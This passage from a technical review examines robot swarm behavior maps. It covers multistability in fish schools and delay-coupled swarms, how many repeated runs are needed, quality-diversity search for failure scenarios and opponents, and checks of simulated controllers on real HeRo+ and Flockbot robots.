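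dP = rP(1 − P)dt + σdW

Here r is the distance from the transition point, and the last term is random noise. P settles near 0, which stands for milling, when r is negative, and near 1 when r is positive. Except at the transition point, there is only one attractor, and the group appears to remember its past because it is slow to leave the old state.

In their sweeps, this memory depends on noise. At the lowest noise level, the group never returned from parallel swimming to milling. At five times that level, it mostly skipped milling on the way back, as in the 2002 experiment. At ten times the lowest level, milling and almost all the memory disappeared.

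The case for a single attractor is incomplete. Chan and Kanso proposed their equation because it reproduces the transition, and they acknowledge that a formal proof would require deriving it from the rules the fish follow. They also fit the time spent milling beyond the transition with Kramers' formula, which describes escape over a barrier, but their equation has no barrier there. The 300-run tests all used random starts, so they could have missed an attractor that only aligned groups reach. A direct test would start many aligned groups at one setting where random starts lead to milling, and run them far longer.

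The distinction matters to an operator because a swarm will finish a slow transition if it has enough time, but it can stay in a true attractor until something disturbs it. Chan and Kanso accept that other fish models are truly bistable when the fish have rotational inertia or swim between walls. Many robots both have inertia and move between walls.

### Switching in real schools

Tunstrøm and colleagues filmed 24 groups of golden shiners for 56 minutes each in a shallow 2.1 m by 1.2 m tank. The fish repeatedly switched between the disordered, milling and polarized states, and larger groups switched less often.

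| Group size | Switches per minute | Share of time milling | Longest period of milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 3% | 17 seconds |
| 70 | 1.4 | 18% | 110 seconds |
| 150 | 1.2 | 36% | 708 seconds |
| 300 | 0.8 | 45% | 1,245 seconds |

A ten-minute film of 300 fish could therefore show only milling. Crowding does not seem to explain the trend, because 30 fish in a tank a tenth of the size did not mill more. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* reports all three states in groups of three, so much smaller groups can switch too.

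Some switches began at the walls, where fish bunched up or lost their alignment. Others began inside the group. In one case, a few fish at the front of a polarized school turned sharply, and the others followed until the leaders could see the tail of the school. The leaders then followed the tail, and the school closed into a ring. The schools entered the transitional range for more than a second 4,119 times, but only 47% of these visits ended in a different state.

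Only some of these switches are evidence of multistability. Fish in the disordered state swam more slowly, so switching into or out of it involved a change in individual behavior. Switches between milling and polarized swimming involved little or no change in speed, density or local order, and Tunstrøm and colleagues conclude that these two states are bistable. The same test is cleaner with robots because experimenters can hold a robot's controller fixed, which they can't do with a fish.

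### Swarms that react to old positions

Robots that communicate by radio respond to where their neighbors were a moment ago. Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms*, analyzed a model in which this delay produces two lasting patterns:

m r̈ᵢ = (α − β|ṙᵢ|²)ṙᵢ + (a/(N − 1)) Σ [rⱼ(t − τ) − rᵢ(t)] + ξᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ is robot i's position and m is its mass. The first term on the right pushes the robot toward a preferred speed. The second pulls it with strength a toward the positions the other N − 1 robots had τ seconds earlier. The term ξᵢ is a small random force.

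In the ring state, the robots spread around a circle whose center stays still. In the rotating state, they bunch together and travel around a circle as a group. Simulations of 100 robots produced both states with m, α, β and a all equal to 1 and a delay of 2.6. The researchers' formulas give the ring a radius of 1 and a period of 6.3. The bunch's orbit has a radius of 0.83 and a period of 4.6.

Hindes and colleagues calculated where each pattern is stable by determining whether small disturbances grow or die away. For a given attraction strength, the ring is stable below one critical delay and the rotating state is stable above another. At some attraction strengths the second threshold is lower than the first, so both patterns are stable at delays between the two. Simulations with 600 robots matched the calculated thresholds closely. The analysis covers only small disturbances, so it does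 not give the size of the basins or how often a random start leads to each pattern.

Because of the delay, two swarms with identical current positions and velocities can also behave differently if their robots have received different old positions. A simulation's initial conditions must therefore include the robots' movements over the previous τ seconds as well as where they are now.

Edwards, deZonia and colleagues tested a closely related model with interacting real and simulated robots in *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020). One real quadrotor flew with 49 simulated ones. Cameras tracked the real one, and a computer stored past positions and calculated the quadrotor's commands, so the researchers could set the delay.

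One run with an attraction strength of 1.5 per second squared started with a delay of 0.01 seconds, which increased by 0.3 seconds every ten seconds. The swarm changed from moving in one direction to a ring at delays between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds, and from a ring to the rotating state between 3.6 and 4.2 seconds. These changes alone are not evidence of multistability, because the delay changed too. The stronger hint of multistability came from three runs with similar starts, in which the ring changed to the rotating state at delays of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.81 seconds.

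Edwards and colleagues attribute this spread to multistability, but slow responses could also contribute. By the model's formula, a ring with this attraction strength takes about 5.1 seconds to turn once, so in the run with published settings the swarm had only about two turns to respond to each new delay. Holding each delay longer, then lowering it back through the same steps, would help separate the two explanations.

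Three small robot boats also ran alongside 12 simulated ones, with collision avoidance added. The ring and rotating states still appeared. When the delay jumped from 0 to 35 seconds, the swarm first shuttled back and forth along a line, then followed an ellipse that widened into a circle. If the run had ended early, the map would have included "shuttling" as a separate behavior.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

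Recent theoretical papers report more cases. Swarmalators are moving agents with an internal rhythm that affects their motion and is affected by it. *The role of asymmetric time delay and its structure in 1D swarmalators* (2026) reports a range of settings in which the agents can either form an ordered pattern or remain unsynchronized. For each setting, it plots the fraction of 50 simulations that ended in each state. *Delay-induced multistability in one-dimensional swarmalators with common intrinsic frequency* (2026) finds that a delay can synchronize agents even when both kinds of interaction between them are repulsive.

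In *Emergent collective behavior of cohesive, aligning particles* (2025), simulated particles formed six kinds of pattern, including long moving "worms". Many settings were multistable even from random starts, so the same settings could produce different patterns without specially chosen starting positions.

There is also evidence from hardware, although the machines differ from the wheeled robots in most behavior maps. In *Bistability and mode cycling in nonreciprocal robotic active solids*, a 2026 conference abstract, spinning robots on the surface of water interacted through magnetic forces and the water's flow, and alternated between a stationary state and a cycling one. *Informational memory shapes collective behavior in intelligent swarms* describes air-table drones that remember past collisions and can switch chaotically between collective states. Restoring the initial conditions for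 such robots requires clearing their memories as well as returning them to their starting positions.

### Effects that look like multistability

Two runs can end differently for reasons that have nothing to do with several attractors.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow transient | Milling that later gives way to parallel swimming | Run longer and see whether the pattern dies out |
| Run cut short | A ring that takes 100 seconds to form | Run longer and see whether new patterns appear |
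| Different number or mix of robots | Larger fish groups that mill more | Keep the number and mix fixed |
| Different physical settings | A change in communication delay | Keep speed, turning rate, sensing and delay fixed |
| Different surroundings | A formation that narrows in a corridor | Keep the arena fixed |

Vega and colleagues observed six outcomes from their ring-forming controller, including a stable circle, an uneven ellipse, a cluster caused by collisions and a swarm split into subgroups. They varied the physical settings, so the six outcomes do not show that any one setting is multistable. *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jond, 2025) describes another borderline case, in which simulated robots adjust two parameters as their batteries drain, gradually moving the group from loose swarming to flocking. The program stays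 the same, but the conditions change with battery charge.

Slow transients are the hardest to recognize. Suppose a temporary pattern lasts 1,000 seconds on average and the swarm is equally likely to leave it at any moment. After 200 seconds, 82% of the runs that entered the pattern are still in it. After 800 seconds the share is 45%, and after 4,000 it is 2%. If the share levels off above zero instead, the pattern is probably an attractor or one of several patterns that the swarm keeps switching between. For practical purposes, a pattern that usually lasts ten hours is permanent on a one-hour mission.

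### Testing one controller many times

A test for multistability keeps the controller, robots and arena fixed and proceeds in five steps:

1. Run the controller from many starting arrangements, with a new random seed each time. The seed determines the simulated noise.
2. Continue some runs for several times the normal length.
3. Disturb settled swarms midway, for example by moving a few robots or turning them around, and check whether the pattern returns.
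4. Raise one setting, such as the delay, in small steps and then lower it again. Start each step from the state in which the last one ended.
5. Store the behavior from every run, along with its start, its seed and any switches.

Running the same start with different seeds shows whether noise can change the outcome, while running different starts without noise shows which basin each one belongs to. In the fourth step, if there is a gap between the upward and downward results and it shrinks when each setting is held longer, that suggests slow responses or noise-driven switching. If the gap remains, it is better evidence of two attractors.

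Some runs should begin with the robots in a ring, a tight cluster or a flock, especially if the controller belongs to a repertoire. Random starts alone are not enough, because 24 robots with random headings are almost never aligned.

### Why averages mislead

Researchers often average descriptors over repeated runs, which helps prevent MAP-Elites from keeping controllers that did well by chance. But if a controller is multistable, the average can describe a behavior that never occurs.

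Suppose a controller always produces a ring in which robots move at speed 0.8, clockwise in half the runs and counterclockwise in the other half. Brown's group rotation is +0.8 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so it averages 0. Angular momentum also averages 0, but averaging doesn't change speed, scatter or radial variance. The averaged descriptor therefore matches that of a two-way circle, in which half the robots go each way, although no run produced one.

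This example is realistic because the direction of milling was random in the simulations of Couzin and colleagues, and the filmed fish milled in both directions equally often. With ten runs per controller, the average rotation can also take any of 11 values from −0.8 to +0.8, depending on how many runs went each way. Novelty search could then reward copies of the same controller as if they behaved differently.

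Averaging polarization P and rotation M across runs causes a similar problem. If half the runs end in a perfect ring (P = 0, M = 1) and half in a perfect flock (P = 1, M = 0), both averages are 0.5. Under the cut-offs used for the golden shiners, these averages count as neither milling nor polarized.

The map should instead list a controller under every behavior it produced, with the number of runs for each. An entry might record 148 clockwise rings, 149 counterclockwise rings and 3 clusters in 300 runs. The three clusters would barely change an average, but a cluster near a doorway could block it.

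### How many runs are enough

If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller produces a behavior from 1% of starts, a single run has a 99% chance of missing it, and n independent runs have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 runs are needed.

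| Share of runs with the behavior | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A behavior that appears in 1% of runs has an 86% chance of never appearing in fifteen runs, the number of repeats in the 2002 sweep. With fifty runs, as in the swarmalator study, that chance is 61%.

The runs have to be independent. Twenty starts with 15 seeds each make 300 runs, but if the start alone determines the outcome, they amount to only 20 tests, which have an 18% chance of showing a behavior that arises from 1% of starts. The percentages also depend on how the researcher chose the starts. A pattern that appears in 1% of runs from random positions may appear in half the runs that begin from a flock.

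Testing all of the roughly 2,000 controllers stored by FFI's search this thoroughly would take about 6,400 hours of processor time, three times as long as the search itself. Each controller would need 299 runs, at about 38 seconds per run. The 16 controllers that Engebraaten selected from the edge of the repertoire would need only about 50 hours in total. A few runs per controller can therefore be enough for exploration, and the full test can be limited to controllers that someone intends to use.

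## Generating the environments and opponents that test a swarm

Running one controller from many starting positions shows which patterns the swarm can settle into in one arena. A tester also needs to know how the swarm performs with clutter, broken robots and opponents. Quality-diversity methods can map this performance if the search collects scenarios in which the swarm does badly instead of controllers that do well.

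### The parts of a scenario search

The scenario parameters are the numbers the search may change, such as the position of each obstacle or the moment when a robot fails. A validity check rejects or repairs impossible scenarios, such as one where a robot starts inside a wall. Descriptors assign each scenario to a cell, and a score measures how badly the swarm performed.

Some descriptors summarize the scenario, such as the density of obstacles, which a tester can set before a run. Others summarize the resulting behavior, such as the smallest distance between two robots, which the tester learns only afterwards. Filling the grid is easy with scenario descriptors, and the hard part is finding a bad case within each cell. With behavior descriptors, the tester may have to search just to reach some of the cells.

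The score should differ between runs even when nothing goes wrong in them. Suppose drones must stay at least 2 m apart. If a run scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the search has no direction until it finds a violation by chance. If the score is instead 2 minus the smallest distance between drones in meters, a run in which that distance is 3 m scores −1 and one in which it is 2.5 m scores −0.5. The search can then move toward a violation in small steps.

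### An illustration with a surveillance swarm

This example uses invented numbers. Twenty robots patrol a walled arena for ten minutes, and the loss is the percentage of the open floor that no robot visits. A scenario lists the obstacles, the starting positions, and which robots fail and when. It is valid if every robot starts on open floor and the obstacles do not cut off any part of the arena. MAP-Elites runs as it does for controllers, except that a mutation moves an obstacle or changes which robots fail or when, and each cell keeps the scenario with the highest loss.

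| Failed robots | No obstacles | 10% of floor blocked | 20% blocked | 30% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 9% | 35% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 14% | 41% |
| 20% | 9% | 38% | 22% | 52% |
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 33% | 61% |

Suppose the operator accepts a loss of up to 25%. A search for the single worst case would return the 61% in the bottom right corner. The tester would learn that the swarm does badly when many robots fail in a very cluttered arena, which is unsurprising.

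The grid also shows that with 30% of the floor blocked, the loss exceeds the limit even when every robot works, so more reliable robots would not solve the problem. In an empty arena, the search found no unacceptable loss with up to 30% of the robots broken.

The 38% loss stands out because the next cell has more obstacles but a smaller loss. When the tester replays the scenario, they might see four robots break down in the only gap between two halves of the arena and trap the others on one side. This could presumably happen with more obstacles too, so the search may have missed a similar scenario in the next cell. The tester can check by adding obstacles elsewhere and running the scenario again.

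Each number is the worst loss the search found, so the true worst loss could be higher. The numbers are not probabilities of failure, because the search deliberately favors bad scenarios.

### Random tests, a single worst case and a map

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) compared these ways of testing in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, using a robot arm that helps a person grasp a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, and the arm guesses which bottle the person wants and moves toward it. Each simulated scenario set the positions of two or three bottles and added five sideways errors, of up to 5 cm each, to the simulated person's steering path. The score was the time taken to reach the right bottle, capped at ten seconds.

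MAP-Elites, uniform random sampling and CMA-ES each generated 10,000 scenarios in each of five trials. CMA-ES is an optimizer that searches for a single best solution, which here means the worst failure. The table gives the average share of cells filled.

| Axes of the map | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle distance and how rational the steering looks, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
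| Bottle distance and steering error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Bottle distance and steering error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

CMA-ES concentrated on regions with severe failures. Random sampling missed much of the map because it rarely produced small steering errors. The steering error is the square root of the sum of the five squared errors, so it is small only if all five are small. If each of the five is equally likely to take any value from −5 to 5 cm, the steering error is typically about 6.5 cm and falls below 1 cm in only one scenario in 19,000. More than half of batches of 10,000 random scenarios would contain no such case.

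The most surprising failure occurred when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. When one bottle stood close behind another, the arm stopped at the front one even though the person was steering toward the one behind. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the program's cost function, which drops near a bottle and so makes the program overestimate the probability that the nearest bottle is the target. The simulated person also pushed more gently near each point on the path, so the arm's own movement could cancel the push. Removing the drop in cost fixed the problem. A real user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way.

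Random testing could fill more cells than the coverage figures suggest. Bottle distance and steering error both follow directly from the scenario parameters, so a tester could draw random scenarios evenly across those two axes. This method would still not search for the worst scenario within each cell.

### Invalid scenarios and slow simulations

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023), some tasks had several separate work areas, and random arrangements often put objects outside these areas or overlapping one another. The program repaired each arrangement by moving the objects the shortest total distance possible. But this placed stray objects at the edge of a work area, so nothing steered the search toward the middle. The researchers therefore lowered each scenario's score according to how much repair it needed.

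A surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the result of a run, reduced the number of simulations the search needed. The search looks for scenarios that the network predicts will go badly, simulates them and retrains the network on the results. Without these simulations, the search could fill its map with scenarios the network had predicted wrongly.

After 10,000 real simulations, both versions of this method had significantly higher QD-scores than MAP-Elites in two of three experiments, with no significant difference in the third. In the joystick task, they found failures where steering was nearly perfect and the bottles were far apart. The 2020 map had shown the arm working efficiently in that region, and Bhatt and colleagues again found no failures there with MAP-Elites. A cell may therefore look safe only because the search missed the failures there.

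Simulations of large groups can be much slower. In *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) searched for shelf layouts for warehouses with up to 200 robots. Repairing one layout took up to two minutes, and evaluating it took up to ten. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 evaluations in one search would take 69 days on a single machine, so they also used a surrogate.

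Their validity check required that robots be able to travel between any two working locations without crossing a shelf, that every pickup point touch a shelf, and that every shelf touch at least two pickup points. The repair program changed as few tiles as possible while meeting these rules and keeping the required number of shelves.

This was a search for good environments, scored by tasks completed per time step. A central planner directed the robots, so they were not a swarm in the sense used here, but the study shows how much the surroundings can matter when the robots and their software stay the same. With one of the two planners, every run on conventional layouts ended in congestion, defined as more than half the robots waiting at once. With the best new layouts, no run ended in congestion in three of the four warehouse setups. In the largest warehouse, the planner could handle more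 than 300 robots, up from fewer than 150.

The comparison somewhat favors the new layouts because, in three of the setups, Zhang and colleagues chose the number of robots at which throughput in the conventional layout fell sharply. With few robots, the conventional and new layouts performed about equally well.

Averaging only successful runs can rank a less reliable system first, as happened in the most crowded setup. The best layout from the surrogate search completed 4.28 tasks per step, compared with 4.08 for the best layout from MAP-Elites, but those averages exclude runs with congestion. Only 3 of 10 runs avoided congestion with the surrogate layout, compared with 8 of 10 with the MAP-Elites layout.

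### Failures that another policy could avoid

Some valid scenarios are so harsh that no controller could succeed in them. A search for failures will find many of these, although they reveal little about the controller being tested. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, MADRID, that avoids this problem by scoring regret. Regret is the gap between what a trained controller achieves and what a better one could have achieved.

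They tested TiZero, a policy for simulated 11-a-side football that had trained for 45 days. Because nobody knows the best possible policy, they estimated regret with a set of reference policies:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if its opponent scores and 0 if nobody does. Suppose TiZero plays a copy of itself from a certain position and neither team scores. If a reference policy scores against TiZero from the same position, the regret is 1. If TiZero had conceded a goal to its copy, the regret would be 2. The researchers averaged four repetitions because the game is partly random.

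Each scenario set the positions of the ball and 20 players, leaving the goalkeepers near their goals. For each of 51 reference policies, the map had 160 cells for the position of the ball, or 8,160 cells in total. Forty-eight of these policies were earlier versions of TiZero, and the other three were the game's built-in bots. Each run lasted 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

In about 90% of the stored scenarios, a reference policy did better than TiZero, even though TiZero was stronger than the reference policies on average from random positions. The search kept scenarios for their high regret, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often TiZero makes mistakes in general. A second baseline kept an archive but generated every scenario from scratch. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, which suggests that mutating known failures helped.

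The failures included passes to offside players, shots from poor angles and unforced own goals. TiZero's players also sprinted all the time and struggled to defend against an opponent that ran slowly with the ball. Tests against a copy of TiZero would probably not reveal this weakness, because the copy sprints too.

Some high scores would probably fall on retesting, because four repetitions are too few to rule out luck. The players can start almost anywhere on the field, and the search did not check whether their positions could arise in a match. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the football findings and presents the method as adaptable to other domains, but football is very different from a swarm of robots with one sensor each.

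### Robot swarms in varied environments

QED, the method that Bossens and Tarapore used for fault recovery, varies environments for simulated robot swarms, but it does so to evolve controllers. Each search evaluated about 2.4 million controllers, running each one 50 times for 400 simulated seconds per run, and took about 900 hours on a 40-core computer.

The tests covered 250 random combinations of faults, and the results varied greatly by task. In flocking, every repertoire still lost 60% to 80% of its original performance after the program picked the best stored controller. All ten robots ran the same controller, and Bossens and Tarapore point out that a robot with a weak left wheel and one with a weak right wheel need different controllers to move together.

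Varied environments also had a drawback when there were no faults. In the dispersion task, the best QED controllers reached 81% to 87% of the highest performance seen, while the best from the other repertoires reached 93% to 100%. This complicates the recovery figures because they compare each repertoire with its own performance before the faults, and a repertoire that starts lower has less performance to lose.

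An environment can prepare a swarm for a fault it has never encountered. In one recorded example from the border-patrol task, robots with one weak wheel circled on the spot. They caused a traffic jam with the other repertoires, but the QED controller kept the working robots close to the walls and clear of the broken ones. Performance fell by 2% with the QED controller and by 7% to 8% with the others. Bossens and Tarapore attribute this smaller drop largely to the controller having evolved among more and faster robots, where avoiding others mattered more.

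Their grid of environments could also test one chosen controller. Running it 50 times in each of the 4,096 environments would take 204,800 runs, less than 0.2% of the number used to evolve one repertoire, so no search over environments would be needed. However, the average loss in each environment might not reveal a rare arrangement of obstacles that traps the swarm. Finding such arrangements would require a search over obstacle positions.

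### Opponents that evolve in turn

A map made with one opponent contains only the failures that this opponent can cause. Random opponents add variety, but most of them may be too weak to put the swarm under pressure. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, therefore evolve both sides of a contest in turn. Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, funded the work. Their method, GAME, proceeds as follows:

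1. Generate a set of random Blue controllers and keep them fixed.
2. Evolve Red controllers against them, with a separate archive for each Blue opponent.
3. Sort the stored Red controllers into groups by behavior and pick the best from each group.
4. Keep these Red controllers fixed and evolve the Blue side against them, then continue to alternate.

At the end of each generation, the selected controllers play against the fixed ones they evolved to beat. The results provide a starting set for the side that evolves in the next generation.

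In two of the three test domains, CLIP computed the behavior descriptor from video frames of each contest. The domain closest to swarm robotics was a battle game with 160 simulated units on each side. All the units on a side ran the same behavior tree. They could see only 15 m on a map 100 m wide, but they could share a target position. Each run had 20 generations of 100,000 battles.

In one of three runs, the share of Red controllers that attacked the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40%, while the share of Blue controllers that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Anne and colleagues interpret this as an arms race. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs, so a tester who relied on only one of those runs would not have met this kind of opponent.

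In the other two domains, soft robots wrestled for the center of an arena and card players built decks. In these domains, the researchers also ran searches with fixed opponents.

| Domain | Coverage with GAME | Coverage with fixed opponents | Tournament between the best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-robot wrestling | 38.8% | 42.5% | GAME significantly stronger |
| Card decks | 27% to 38% | 62% to 72% | GAME significantly stronger in 7 of 10 comparisons, no significant difference in 3 |

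Fixed opponents produced fuller maps but weaker competitors. In wrestling, a robot scores by being closer to the center than its opponent, so it gains nothing from becoming faster if its opponent is slow. The settings partly explain the gap in coverage for card decks, because GAME divided its 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, leaving only 20 cells for each.

These results measure how strong the evolved controllers are, not how many faults GAME would find in a finished swarm. GAME keeps changing both sides, whereas a tester has a fixed controller. The tester could take a varied set of opponents from GAME, run them against that controller and keep mutating the ones that expose problems. Without this last step, the opponents would have adapted only to other controllers and could miss weaknesses specific to this one.

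All the battles used the same random seed. Repeating one tournament with another seed barely changed the ranking of the controllers, but it changed individual scores by an average of 0.18, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. A single lost battle is therefore weak evidence of a lasting weakness, so it is important to repeat battles with different seeds.

### Sorting failures by cause

The 200 failures in a map may come from only a few distinct faults. In the joystick study, noisy steering and a row of bottles led to failures in different parts of the map, but removing the same term from the cost function fixed the examples of both kinds of failure. A tester can apply this method to a whole map by changing the suspected part of the controller and rerunning every stored failure to see how many disappear and which ones need another explanation.

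Finding the cause of a failure can also suggest a better axis for the map. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had used the distance between two bottles as an axis, but the surprising failure depended on whether one bottle stood behind the other. They propose adding a measure of alignment and searching again.

Validity checks remove impossible scenarios but leave improbable ones, such as a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that such extreme cases are easy to find and unlikely to occur. In the surveillance example, four robots breaking down in the same gap is much more plausible if a wet patch of floor stopped them all than if their faults were independent. Recording a possible cause for each failure lets the tester examine the plausible ones first and keep the rest, which may still expose a programming error.

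Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of their scenarios with a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated person's movements. They wanted to show that the failures could occur outside the simulator, and did not try to measure how often. They explain that because the failures are rare, a study in which people moved freely would need very many participants.

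## Checking mapped behaviors on real robots

A map made in simulation can contain simulation artifacts, which are behaviors that exist only because the simulator differs from reality. It can also omit behaviors that the real robots will perform. Running the mapped controllers on hardware exposes the artifacts, but omissions are harder to find because nobody knows which controllers would reveal them.

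A mapped behavior that occurs only in simulation mainly wastes a designer's time, but a real behavior missing from the map can be dangerous, because a reviewer may approve the swarm without knowing about it.

### Making the simulated robots worse

Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, proposed a way to avoid artifacts without building a detailed simulator. They call it Reality-to-Simulation-to-Reality for Swarms, or RSRS, and it has four steps:

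1. Measure how well the real robots move and sense.
2. Build a simple simulator from the measurements, but exaggerate the errors so that the simulated robots are less capable than the real ones.
3. Explore in simulation and record which settings produce which behavior.
4. Try the most promising settings on the real robots. If the results disagree, change the robots or the simulator and repeat.

The reasoning behind step 2 is that a pattern that forms among robots with poor steering and eyesight should form even more easily among better ones. In symbols, the researchers hope that:

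B_r(E) ≥ B_s(E)

B_r and B_s are the probabilities that the real and simulated swarms produce the behavior under conditions E.

Researchers tested the method on Flockbots, two-wheeled robots 15 cm across. They timed five of the robots on a 2 m track. Three robots with a set speed of 25 mm/s averaged between 21 and 23 mm/s. The infrared sensor detected a robot 5% to 8% of the time when none was nearby, and the robots read it only every 130 milliseconds. In the simulator, the researchers widened the spread of speeds and shrank the area in which a robot could see others.

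The target behavior was the rotating ring that Brown and colleagues call cyclic pursuit. Nine Flockbots formed it in the first full trial, using settings taken from the simulator. Across nine trials with different settings, the simulated and real results matched in five. In the other four, the real robots formed the ring more easily than the simulated ones.

Those four trials fit the inequality, but they are also omissions, because the real swarm formed rings at settings where the simulator predicted none. Making the simulated robots worse therefore reduces artifacts but adds omissions. This suits a designer who wants a ring, but not a reviewer who needs to know whether a ring could form and block a corridor.

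The researchers also tried the method on small blimps and on another ground robot, and neither produced any useful behavior in the harsher simulator. They concluded that the real robots had no chance of succeeding. By their own reasoning, this doesn't follow, since a real robot could still succeed if it performs better than the simulated one.

Extra noise can sometimes help a swarm. For example, wheel slip can free real e-pucks from deadlock, so a simulator with too much slip could show a swarm gathering when the real one would stay stuck.

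### Eight robots in a small arena

Mattson and colleagues (2025) combined RSRS with novelty search and ran the results on real robots. They started with HeRo, an open-source, 3D-printed robot with two wheels, and tried to make a group of them perform cyclic pursuit using controllers from earlier work. The problems they met led them to change both the robots and the simulator.

| Problem on the real robots | Remedy |
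|---|---|
| Robots jammed when one hit another's wheel | A bump shield around each robot |
| The infrared sensor could not see past 25 cm and missed half the robots at that distance | A laser sensor that detects robots up to 2 m away |
| The encoders, which measure wheel rotation, often misread | Encoders in a new position, driven directly by the wheel |
| At high speed, robots had too little time to sense one another | A speed limit of 9 cm/s and 1.6 radians per second, down from 20 and 3 |
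| Robots rubbed against walls and each other, while simulated ones slid | Simulated friction, adjusted by hand until collisions looked right |

The improved robot, HeRo+, costs about $80. Eight of them ran in a 170 by 142 cm arena. Its walls were only 5 cm high, below the sensor's line of sight, so the sensor detected only other robots. The simulator placed the robots at random on 8 of 12 starting points, and the researchers copied those positions and headings with the real robots as closely as they could.

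The speed limit made sensing nearly perfect but narrowed the map. The limit keeps 45% of the range of driving speeds and 53% of the range of turning rates. A controller sets both values for each of two sensor readings, so the limit keeps 0.45² × 0.53², or about 6%, of the controllers that the motors allow. Many of the excluded controllers are faster versions of included ones. But a faster robot senses its neighbors less reliably, so the swarm might behave differently, and the map is valid only for robots that stay within the limit.

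### How many controllers worked

The three searches with Brown's features and the three with the learned embedding returned 60 controllers. Half of them showed a coherent group behavior in simulation, and the researchers ran those 30 on the robots. For comparison, they ran three more searches with the embedding in an unadjusted simulator, which used the original HeRo's dimensions and top speeds and had frictionless collisions.

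| Simulator | Coherent controllers | Worked at the first attempt | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 30 | 20 (67%) | 27 (90%) |
| Unadjusted | 18 | 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) |

The paper gives the first success rate as 70%, but 20 of 30 is 67%. Its breakdown by behavior also lists only 17 controllers from the unadjusted simulator. Neither error changes the conclusion that measuring the robots helped a great deal.

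The 30 controllers came from two kinds of search, so a fairer comparison uses only the searches with the learned embedding. In Mattson and colleagues' breakdown, all 15 controllers that these searches found with the measured simulator worked within three attempts, compared with 5 of the 17 found with the unadjusted simulator. The three failures with the measured simulator therefore came from the searches with Brown's features. Those searches returned 13 aggregation controllers and two cyclic pursuit controllers, so at least one of the failures was an aggregation controller. The abstract's claim that all discovered behaviors could run on the robots is true of the kinds of behavior, although some individual controllers failed.

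Of the 12 listed failures from the unadjusted simulator, three were controllers for milling and three for wall following. The other six were for aggregation (four) and cyclic pursuit (two), both of which HeRo+ robots can perform. A map can therefore list a behavior that the robots can perform but pair it with a controller that doesn't produce it.

The unadjusted simulator lacked the friction, the speed limit and the shape of the bump shield, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

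### Why wall following and milling disappeared

A robot that drives into a frictionless wall at an angle slides along it. On a real wall, friction can hold the robot in place. In a simple model, the robot pushes with force F at an angle θ to the wall. The part of the push directed along the wall is F cos θ, and friction can resist with up to μF sin θ, where μ measures how rough the contact is. The robot slides only if:

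cos θ > μ sin θ

With a friction coefficient of μ = 0, a robot driving into a wall slides along it at any angle to the wall below 90 degrees. With μ = 0.5, it sticks at any angle steeper than about 63 degrees, so a controller that relies on steep contact will leave its robots pressed against the wall.

Milling failed on the real robots because they collided. Milling robots never settle into an even ring, so they often meet head-on, and the real robots could not slip past one another as the simulated ones did.

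Brown and colleagues had reported both behaviors as discoveries in 2018, along with dispersal. Of the three, only dispersal worked on HeRo+ robots. The capability model was still of the same kind, because it lists sensors, memory and actuators but not friction or body shape. A claim that robots with one binary sensor can follow walls is therefore incomplete unless it also states the assumed physics. For example, a robot with rollers around its edge might follow walls well.

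Mattson and colleagues conclude that their measured simulator correctly excluded milling and wall following. Two results support this: three controllers for each behavior failed on the robots, and none of the searches in the measured simulator returned either behavior. But some other controller might still produce one of them on HeRo+ robots, particularly since each search returned only ten controllers for a person to examine.

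### How to judge success

The researchers judged success by eye and only for the group as a whole. They did not expect each robot to follow its simulated path, which is reasonable for a swarm, but they also gave no numerical limit for how uneven a ring could be and still pass. Allowing three attempts makes the test lenient too. A controller that works a third of the time has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − (2/3)³). The first-attempt rate is therefore a better guide for an operator who needs the behavior every time.

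The length of a trial also affects the result. Vega and colleagues (2025) tested the ring and evenly spaced dispersal on TurboPi robots, which detect one another by the green balls on top of them. Six robots formed a stable ring. Seven formed a ring that the simulator had predicted would last, but it gradually broke apart, so a shorter trial would have looked successful. Dispersal was more robust and appeared in every trial.

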